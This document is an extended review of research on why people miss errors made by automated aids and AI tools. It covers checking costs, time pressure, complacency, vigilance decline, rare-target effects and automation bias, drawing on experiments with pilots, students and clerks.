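### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In many experiments, people did not catch more AI errors when the AI explained its answers, although designers have often hoped they would. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort to check as the task itself. For example, checking an AI's calorie estimate for a meal by adding up the calories of each ingredient takes about as much work as estimating the total without the AI.

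Five studies tested this idea with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route. When its answer was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so a participant could discover the mistake by following the route instead of solving the maze.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In large mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people with the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave other participants the same route in words, as a long list of steps such as "left, up, right". These people accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as those who had no explanation.

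In the version that made errors most obvious, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Checking then took almost no effort, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may not be zero. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

These results fit the checking rule well, but the mazes favoured it in two ways. First, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave participants no feedback during the test trials, so that their opinion of the AI would not change. The studies therefore isolate the effects of effort and reward, but leave out the learning that happens in a real job. Second, the explanation for every wrong answer contained a visible error, which is unusual, and an AI's fluent written argument for refusing a claim may not contain one.

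The Los Angeles court assistant's links to quoted passages served the same purpose as the highlighted route. They made it easier to check what the assistant found, but such links help less if it quotes a genuine passage and misses another one, forty pages later, that contradicts it.

### Time pressure

When time is short, a minute spent checking is harder to spare because more tasks compete for it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured this effect with logic puzzles in which people used a list of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%.

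In the second experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, either without a clock or with timers that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation from the start, the timers cut the average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41. The timed group followed 59% of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations, compared with 41% in the untimed group, but its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 74% compared with 77%. Among people without AI advice, accuracy fell from 66% without timers to 51% with them.

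Whether the hurried group relied on the AI too much depends on how much harm an error does. If an inferior medicine counts as half right, people working at the hurried pace would gain about 22 points and lose about 8 in 20 minutes, compared with 12 and 4 for the unhurried group. The unhurried group did better only if each point lost did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a point gained did good. That seems likely for real medicines, but less likely for sorting holiday photographs.

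Habits formed under time pressure can also persist after the pressure ends. In the first experiment, 159 people did four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. Once they had worked under time pressure, they behaved much the same without it. The experiment did not find a statistically significant rise in over-reliance under pressure, possibly because the habit carried over into the untimed shifts used for comparison. An insurer that rushes its clerks through a backlog after a storm may therefore find them still checking lightly after the backlog is cleared, although twenty minutes of puzzles is weak evidence about months of office work.

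### The cost of putting an error right

A clerk who finds an error usually has to do something about it, such as calculate the right amount or write to the customer. If correcting an error costs *k*, finding it saves only *L* − *k*, and checking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × (*L* − *k*) exceeds *c*. With a correction cost of €20, the threshold in the example rises from 1.43% to 1.59%. People may also leave a small error they have noticed to avoid the work of correcting it.

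In *OmniScribble* (2026), users of an AI tool for animating sketches accepted most of its proposals immediately, including imperfect ones when a better version did not seem worth the wait. Asking the AI to try again could spoil parts of the scene that already worked, so they often made the last adjustments by hand. Five of the eight users intervened at least once, which suggests that they accepted proposals by choice and not because they had stopped checking. Eight people are too few to measure how often this happens.

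Making corrections easier does not necessarily make checking easier. *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (2026) compared two ways of correcting an AI's record of a meal. In one, users searched a database and edited the entries themselves. In the other, they told the AI what to change and it produced a new record. Telling the AI took less time and fewer clicks, and 90% of participants preferred it. But each correction produced a new record that users still had to check for errors.

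*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on the effort of correcting errors. The researchers asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to compare figures for greenhouse gas emissions with tables from company reports. Each figure was labelled "according to the AI", but the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors. Half of the participants could reject a figure with one click, while the other half also had to enter the correct figure.

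The participants who had to enter the correct figure rejected fewer figures overall, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but that advantage disappeared when Beck and colleagues accounted for differences between participants. In terms of signal detection theory, the extra work seems to have made people less ready to report an error without making them worse at recognising one. An employer should worry about this if missed errors cost much more than unnecessary changes.

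The checking rule fits two other results less well. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong. This should have changed participants' estimates of *p*, but it had no clear effect on how they treated the next seven figures. Participants may have judged each figure separately, or started with a firm opinion of AI that three examples could not change. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey beforehand, those with a lower opinion of AI let fewer errors pass and were more accurate overall.

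A bonus for accuracy did not help either, unlike the higher reward in the maze study. It was only £0.75 and went to the best 10%, so it was worth an average of 7.5 pence per participant for the whole task. Many participants may also have been unable to do better. They caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. If *d* is low because people do not know what an error looks like, raising the reward for catching one achieves little.

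Beck and colleagues suggest having one group check the figures and another correct them. The checkers would then have no reason to accept a doubtful figure to save themselves the work of correcting it. However, the second group would have to reread the table, so the employer would pay for some of the same work twice.

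## Do people watch reliable automation too little?

Early experiments on complacency mostly counted the failures people missed. Later ones also recorded where people looked, and some compared how much they looked at with a standard for how much they should have.

### A flight simulation with four gauges

In 1981, the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener asked whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiment to show complacency's effect on performance. In the experiment, 40 people operated a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions.

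In the main version, participants did three jobs at once. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised an automatic system that managed four gauges. When a pointer moved out of range, the system normally showed a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. Sometimes it failed to react, and a green "OK" light stayed on while the pointer remained out of range. Participants had ten seconds from the start of such a fault to notice it and press the right key.

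An earlier technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes this design in detail. The study had 24 adult participants. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 of the 16 faults caught (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

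People whose automation kept changing in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. People whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer, and the difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the last 20 minutes of the experiment, the automation stopped working altogether. The constant-reliability group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group.

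When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. So the poor detection in the main version of the experiment depended on participants having other work to do.

Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if its behavior doesn't change. By this explanation, people would not form a fixed view of automation whose behavior varies.

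Performance depended on whether the automation's reliability was steady, not on its level. Within the constant group, people whose automation missed seven faults did no better than people whose automation missed two, though this comparison was weak because each level had only about six people if the groups were equal in size. The usual summary, that people watch reliable automation less, therefore goes beyond this result.

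Poor monitoring also did less damage than you would expect from the detection rates. Suppose the better system catches 14 of 16 faults and its operator catches 30% of the remaining two, while the worse system catches 9 and its operator catches 80% of the remaining seven. Each pair catches 14.6 faults on average. The difference in monitoring would affect the result only if the automation stopped working and one of the operators had got out of the habit of looking.

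### How often a good monitor would look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that experiments like this one do not demonstrate complacency, because even an operator who divides her attention optimally will be looking elsewhere when some failures happen. In their view, a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if she checked the gauge less often than an optimal monitor would have.

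In the simulation, a fault lasted ten seconds, so a person who glanced at a gauge every 20 seconds would catch half of the faults. Whether she should glance every ten seconds instead depends on how much looking away harms her steering and how bad a missed fault is. The participants had no figures for either. They had been told to concentrate on the other two jobs, and some may have missed faults because they followed that instruction.

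The objection also has a moral side. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, discussing accident investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki as saying that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". The standard Moray and Inagaki propose can work for or against the operator. Someone who looks too seldom is complacent even if she is lucky and misses nothing.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation of this kind, found the one with the lowest penalty, and compared it with data from earlier participants. In their model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation deviated from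 it more than others did, which supports the claim that they monitored too little. But their monitoring became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor detection.

Their conclusion depends on penalties that the researchers chose and the participants never saw. The best strategy changes with the penalty assigned to a missed fault.

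The 1992 report contains evidence that doesn't require weighing missed faults against performance on other tasks. Both groups had the same instructions and, on average, the same number of faults to catch. The variable group caught more of them, and did not steer or manage fuel measurably worse. The constant group could probably have monitored better without doing measurably worse at those tasks either. This is a fairly good case that the constant group watched too little, although it rests on how many faults people detected, because nobody recorded where they were looking.

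### Where operators look

Later experiments did record where people looked. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave air traffic controllers an aid that warned them when two aircraft were on course to come too close. When the aid failed to flag a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who detected it. The study links missed failures to less looking among professionals, but it does not establish how often they should have looked.

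Two teams moved the automated task to the centre of the screen because a gauge at the edge is easy to neglect. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people still missed failures. Evidently, people can miss a failure in plain view if their attention is on the joystick.

Pilots learn to check a particular display to confirm that the autopilot has entered the mode they selected. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) compared twenty airline pilots with this standard by tracking their eyes during a demanding one-hour flight in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots watched altitude, speed and other basic readings much more than that display, often failed to confirm their selections, and overlooked changes that the autopilot made by itself. Sometimes they looked at the display but did not grasp what the new mode meant for the aircraft. Sarter and colleagues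 blamed this partly on uninformative displays and on gaps in pilots' knowledge of the automation.

Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had participants run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. A known set of readings would confirm or rule out each diagnosis, which gave the researchers a standard for sufficient checking. They counted how many of those readings each participant opened before accepting the aid's answer. On average, participants opened only part of the set.

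People clearly fell short of the stated standard, but that standard is strict. Whether they checked too little under the checking rule also depends on the cost of a reading and the loss from a wrong repair.

### Failures that come once

Real automation fails far less often than twice in ten minutes. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review by Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), mentions systems that fail once in ten million hours of use. Experiments can't run that long, so researchers make the automation fail once or twice and see who notices.

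In 1989 Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone had people watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours, some with an automated aid that failed once early and once late. The researchers expected the aid's reliability to make people complacent. Participants responded more slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. They had no other task, so the result agrees with the single-task version of the 1993 experiment.

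Robert Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) got a less reassuring result when the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, and fewer noticed it when they also had manual tasks. But whether someone noticed a single failure is very weak evidence of how often they had been looking.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. Practice on a system that rarely fails may even add to the problem, because it mostly teaches people not to expect failures.

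### When automation takes over more of the job

Automation can collect information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to study the effects of automating more of these steps, which they call a higher degree of automation. For the insurance clerk, a program that highlights the relevant clause of the policy would automate analysis, and one that proposes refusing the claim would also automate the choice of action.

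With more automation, people and machines together did better at routine work, and people's workload fell somewhat. But people with more automation also knew less about what was going on and did worse when it failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely once the automation had moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

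Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off when licensed operators worked in full-scale simulators of nuclear power plants. They doubted that results from students doing simple tasks carry over to such settings. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator studies had not properly tested the effect. It remains unclear how far the trade-off extends to trained crews who can rely on procedures and colleagues.

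Even where the effect is real, it reflects more than how well people monitor. A person may handle a failure badly because she noticed it late, had lost track of the process, or was out of practice. Only late noticing could be due to complacency, and the combined figures do not separate the three causes.

### Attention that fades

People can also miss failures without choosing to save effort. Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching an uneventful display came from research on such lapses. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint signals late in their watch. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps. Twelve times every half-hour it made a double step, and they had to press a key when they saw one. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. This decline in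 detection over time is called the vigilance decrement.

Grier and colleagues (2003) attribute the vigilance decrement to the limits of effortful attention, which runs down because monitoring demands so much of it. They reject the traditional view that monitoring is tedious but undemanding. If boredom were the cause, the observer could do better by trying harder. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, goes further and argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. If either is right, a manager who tells a tired observer to try harder is asking for effort she has already been making.

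Other researchers study what people think about when their attention leaves the task. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler, who asked pilots about their thoughts while they prepared to land. With more automation and nothing to do, the pilots were more inclined to think about unrelated things and did not use the free time to plan the rest of the flight.

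Complacency might cause such mind wandering, since a person who trusts the autopilot could feel free to think about other things. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested this with 16 employees of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The employees supervised an autopilot as it steered a drone around obstacles, and they took over when it chose the wrong side. The autopilot made 5 mistakes in 67 encounters on one day and 27 on another. About every two minutes, a question about what they had been thinking appeared on a second screen.

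Participants trusted the worse autopilot less and found supervising it more demanding, but their minds wandered to unrelated matters about equally often with both autopilots. Unrelated thoughts became more common over time, rising from 30% of answers in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. While their minds wandered, participants had smaller pupils and rated the task as less demanding, which suggests they were less engaged in it.

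With 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of reliability. But it does show that low trust does not keep attention on the task. An overseer's mind may still wander after forty minutes, even if they know that the program is often wrong.

### Targets that are rare

Most people who oversee office software review cases one at a time, as baggage screeners and radiologists do, rather than watching a display. In such work, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

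When targets are rare, people give up the search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Signal detection theory can show the effect of wanting stronger evidence. Suppose that pictures without a tool give an impression of average strength 0 and pictures with one give an impression of average strength 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The observer reports a tool whenever the impression exceeds her threshold. The table compares Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers with an imaginary observer who sets her threshold to minimize the total number of misses and false alarms.

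| Pictures with a target | Targets the volunteers missed | Targets the imaginary observer misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 1% | 30% | 51% |

When 1% of pictures contain a target, the imaginary observer misses half of the targets but makes only about 6 errors per 1,000 pictures. If she had kept the threshold that suited the 50% condition, she would have missed far fewer targets but made about 67 errors, nearly all of them false alarms. So someone trying to be right as often as possible should be expected to miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. In this model, a 30% miss rate is best for someone who considers a miss about five times as bad as a false alarm. That may be reasonable for tools in a picture, but it would be far too lax for bombs in luggage.

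Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) suspected that some of these misses were slips of the finger. People who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row start to press the key before they have finished looking. When participants could correct their previous answer, the prevalence effect disappeared. But Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

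The effect also occurs in professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer, a few at a time, into the ordinary work of a breast screening clinic, where well under 1% of women have the disease. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a set where half the cases had cancer. By contrast, David Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on accuracy. But they measured how well readers could tell normal from abnormal images at any threshold, so their result is compatible with readers seeing just as well but reporting fewer abnormalities when these are rare.

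An experiment by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018) found the same pattern in an office task. People sorting email detected a smaller share of malicious messages when 1% of messages were malicious than when 20% were.

The claims clerk's catch rate therefore probably falls as the program improves, even if she opens every file. But if she catches 84% of errors when one proposal in ten is wrong and 70% when one in a hundred is wrong, the errors that reach customers still fall from 160 to 30 per 10,000 claims. Figures from visual search also may not apply well to comparing a sum with an invoice, where the clerk knows exactly where to look.

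### Is complacency an explanation?

Sidney Dekker and Hollnagel wanted to drop the concept of complacency. In *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004), they use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that sounds like a scientific explanation. They argue that complacency replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into things researchers can measure, that no observation could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for.

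An investigator who uses the word "complacency" carelessly reasons in a circle, saying that the crew missed a warning because they were complacent and citing the missed warning as proof. The coding manual for NASA's database of aviation incidents, as Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues quote it, defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". A person coding a written report cannot observe self-satisfaction, and she knows that the assumption was unjustified mainly because something went wrong.

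The same doubt applies to a figure that Gouraud and colleagues take from Mosier's analysis of that database. Of the incidents in which analysts suspected over-reliance on automation, 77% involved a probable failure of vigilance. But these are all cases that went wrong, and pilots may have been just as inattentive on thousands of flights that nobody reported.

Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens answered in 2008 by defending the related concepts of mental workload, trust in automation and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around her). They argued that researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires, and can use all three to predict performance. On this view, a concept's scientific value depends on what it predicts, even if it began as an everyday word.

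Their answer is convincing for complacency when the measure is independent of the failure. If a camera shows that a controller looks at the radar less often when the aid is on, and controllers who look less go on to miss more conflicts, the explanation is no longer circular, because it could have turned out to be false. Incident reports rarely contain such a measure, so Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism still applies to them.

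*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* notes that researchers knew well when complacency occurs and how to prevent it, but had no strong psychological theory of why it occurs. To provide one, it simulates an operator with a network of simple connected units.

In the most influential account, a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency by how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people attend more to the ones they do by hand and less to the automated one, which can be sensible when the automation is reliable. The size of this shift depends on the person, the situation and the machine, and each period without a visible failure encourages a further shift. They argue that automation bias depends partly on the same processes, since a person may look at evidence that contradicts the automation without taking it in.

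This account removes much of the blame, because people don't have to be careless to attend to the joystick they are holding. It also explains why detection was so good when the gauges were the only task. It fits the 1992 data less well. If participants with constant automation had moved their attention to steering and fuel, they should have done those jobs better than the other group, but they did not. Perhaps the scores were too coarse to show a small gain, or the attention went somewhere else, as it did for the drone supervisors at ONERA.

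The 1972 accident of an Eastern Airlines L-1011, which Gouraud and colleagues recount, fits the attentional account well. The crew concentrated on a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. Saying that one problem had everyone's attention is more informative than calling the crew complacent about the autopilot, and it also suggests a remedy, which is to have one pilot do nothing but fly.

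### Can a questionnaire identify complacent people?

If some people are more prone to complacency than others, employers might want to identify them. Indramani Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire for this purpose in 1993, the complacency-potential rating scale. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements about familiar machines, for example that automatic landing systems have made air travel safer, or that they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

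Most of these statements concern trust. A person can correctly agree that automatic landing has made flying safer and still watch an autopilot closely. Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues at NASA found in 2001 that people with high scores on the scale also described themselves as more easily bored (a correlation of 0.60) and more prone to everyday lapses of attention (0.71). Correlations this high between questionnaires may partly reflect people's general habits in answering them.

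*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, the 2019 article by Stephanie Merritt and colleagues, finds further weaknesses in the scale. Some of its statements are dated, referring to video recorders and library card catalogues. The analysis that originally sorted the statements into four groups (confidence, reliance, trust and safety) used only 139 people, and later researchers often ignored the groups and combined all the responses into one score. Merritt and colleagues could not obtain the whole scale, because the original publication lists only 12 of its 16 statements.

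They wrote ten new statements about busy situations in which monitoring competes with other work, and gave them to 475 people online. The answers fell into two groups. Those about using automation to lighten one's workload were moderately related to the old scale. Those about monitoring itself were not, which suggests that for 25 years researchers had been measuring something other than people's attitude to monitoring.

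Merritt and colleagues then described situations with a heavy workload and various levels of risk, and asked respondents how often they would monitor the automation in each. Only the monitoring statements were significantly related to the answers, with a correlation of magnitude 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the differences between people. But the respondents were predicting their own behaviour in imaginary situations, and someone who says on a questionnaire that monitoring matters will probably also say she would do it. Merritt and colleagues recommend tracking people's eyes in future studies.

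## Why do people follow wrong automated advice?

Monitoring experiments mostly test whether people look at automation often enough to notice that it has failed. But much automation also recommends actions, and people sometimes follow a wrong recommendation even when the contrary evidence is in plain view. The researchers who named automation bias first studied pilots, who have a computer that warns them of problems and, next to it, instruments they can use to check those warnings.

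### Pilots and a false fire warning

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes an experiment in which 25 airline pilots flew a simulator with modern electronic displays. At certain points the automation failed to carry out an instruction correctly and gave no warning. The pilots missed roughly half of these failures.

The simulator also displayed a false message that an engine was on fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) recounts that during flight preparation the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

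About two-thirds of them also remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, although the simulator had shown none. They may have expected the other signs so strongly that they believed they saw them, or they may have formed the memory later to make sense of what they had done. A questionnaire given after the flight cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Obeying a doubtful fire warning can be reasonable. If ignoring a real fire is 50 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine, a pilot who cannot find out more should shut the engine down whenever the chance of fire is above about 2%. But these pilots could have checked the other indicators, and their mistake was to act before doing so.

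Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable did better, whatever the researchers had told them. This does not show that feeling accountable makes pilots check more, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

The fire experiment had no group without the automated message. Aviation Today mentions another study that compared two kinds of checklist. Of the crews whose checklist automatically sensed the state of the aircraft, 75% shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist.

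### Students with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made a more direct comparison in 1999, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. In eight sessions of just over eight minutes each, 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and map were always right.

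The aid was silent at six of the 100 events and recommended the wrong action at another six. The table shows the average number of events that students handled correctly. The 6.0 in the third row follows from the other figures in its column.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right action | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
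| Recommended a wrong action | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Total | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it did not flag, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, even though a gauge or map on the same screen, which they knew was always right, contradicted each one.

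Even so, the aid improved their overall performance by five events in 100. They gained about 11 events when it was right and lost about 6 when it failed. The aid failed at 12 events in 100, and if their behaviour had stayed the same, it would have stopped helping once it failed at about 20. A worse aid would probably have made them more careful, so the actual threshold may be higher.

The comparison slightly overstates how well the unaided students did. Skitka counted any response to a silent event as noticing it, even pressing the wrong button, but required the right button for ordinary events. This may be why the unaided students seem to have missed so few of the silent events and so many of the others. It does not explain the gap between the two groups, because the same rule applied to both.

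Students with the aid did not steer any better or find the work easier. If they saved attention by leaving the gauges to the aid, it did not show up in their joystick scores, just as it had not in the 1992 monitoring experiments. They also underestimated the aid, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it had announced 94%.

### Two people at the controls

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues tested whether a second person would help. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with the pairs doing half as many sessions of the same task. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

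On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to flag and followed 3.25 of its six wrong recommendations. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, they should both miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size.

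The members of a pair therefore did not act as two independent checks. Skitka suggests social loafing as a cause. This is the tendency to make less effort when others share the task, which earlier psychologists had found in tasks such as clapping and watching for flashes on a screen. The two people also saw the same message at the same moment, so even without loafing, whatever led one to accept it could easily lead the other to accept it too.

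Students who did sums may be a poor model of a trained co-pilot whose job includes challenging the captain. A companion study put professional pilots in two-person crews and still found automation bias, but did not compare them with pilots flying alone.

In the pairs experiment, the researchers also varied what they told students beforehand. Students who learned about the two kinds of error, and how to prevent them, followed an average of 2.6 wrong recommendations, compared with 3.8 for those who received ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every recommendation had no clear effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. None of these measures reduced the number of silent events that students missed.

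### Skipping the check

The simplest explanation is that people apply the checking rule using their own estimates of the effort and benefit of checking, and so don't bother to check an aid that is usually right.

Several findings support this explanation. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong recommendations, with a correlation of 0.66. In Bahner and colleagues' life-support experiments, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not opened all the readings they needed.

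Skitka tested the explanation by removing the effort of checking the gauges. She described an aircraft emergency to 70 students. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. She told the students how often the computer and the gauges were right, in combinations of 50%, 80% and 90%, and asked which engine they would shut down. They mostly followed the more reliable source and showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. If a computer's disagreement made people discount the gauges, it should have done so here. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong advice because they have not looked at the alternative.

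That conclusion is slightly too strong. The students worked on paper, with a percentage printed beside each source, and did not have to steer at the same time. The experiment shows that people can weigh the two sources sensibly when the comparison is easy, but not that they do so at the controls.

In one of Skitka's other two scenarios, a car's on-board computer and its ordinary gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating. In the other, a computer and gauges disagreed about a nuclear reactor. Students tended to side with whichever source recommended acting, even if it was less reliable, unless acting was itself risky, such as stopping the car in a dangerous neighbourhood. The aid in the joystick experiments nearly always recommended pressing a button, so some of the apparent trust in the computer may have been a preference for action.

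### Giving the automation more weight

A person may also check, see that the evidence disagrees, and side with the automation. Whether this is a mistake depends on how good the evidence is. Suppose an insurance clerk's program is right about 95% of claims and her own reading of a photograph is right 80% of the time, with independent errors and only two possible answers. When they disagree, the program is right in 83% of cases, and she should follow it. If she instead checks an invoice that is right 99% of the time, the program is right in only 16% of disagreements.

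Reliable advice can even make it pointless to look. In the drift-diffusion model, a threshold of 1 with clear enough dots meant that people stopped when they were 88% sure. If someone content with 88% certainty hears from a 95% reliable program before the dots appear, she has already passed her threshold. She can answer at once and be wrong less often than she would be without the advice.

Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used a model of this general kind to distinguish advice that adds to a person's evidence from advice that triggers a response more or less by itself. In an air traffic task, people made fewer errors with the aid than without it when its advice was right, and more when it was wrong. Either effect could produce this pattern, so error rates alone cannot show which one occurred.

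Skitka's students had no such excuse for following the aid, because they knew the gauges were always right. Any student who saw and understood the gauge should have ignored the aid. So either the students who followed it did not look at the gauge, or something went wrong after they looked.

### Looking without taking it in

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded what people looked at before they accepted a wrong diagnosis. They paid 56 engineering students €70 and trained them for half a day on essentially the same life-support simulation that Bahner and colleagues had used. When a fault occurred, the student had to find its cause and order the right repair. Each reading was hidden until the student clicked on it, then stayed visible for ten seconds, so the computer could record every reading the student checked.

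Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and some versions of it also proposed or carried out the response. The researchers warned these students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the next one incorrectly.

Up to that point, the students had checked thoroughly, opening on average about 93% of the readings they needed. The figure was 98% for simple faults and 91% for complicated ones. Over time they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, which saved effort without weakening the check.

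When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. Only 7 of the 18 had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but still ordered the wrong repair.

Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because the students had passed a test on the procedures and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 students had looked at the readings without taking them in, like people in experiments on inattentional blindness who fail to notice something unexpected directly in front of them. The pilots in the Boeing 747 simulator who looked at the autopilot's display and still missed its mode may have done the same.

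The evidence for this is the time students spent on each reading. Those who caught the error spent longer than they had with earlier faults, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent about as long as usual. But a student who notices a contradiction will look longer, so the extra time may be a result of noticing rather than its cause. Before the wrong diagnosis, the two groups had spent the same time on each reading, and nothing in their earlier behaviour showed who would catch the error.

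A second experiment, with 88 students, examined the cause more directly. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and how they related to each other. Students who had opened the right readings but could not report them had looked without taking them in, while those who could report the contradiction but had followed the aid anyway had discounted the contradiction. Manzey and colleagues concluded that wrong decisions can come from incomplete checks, discounting of contradictory readings, and inattentive looking.

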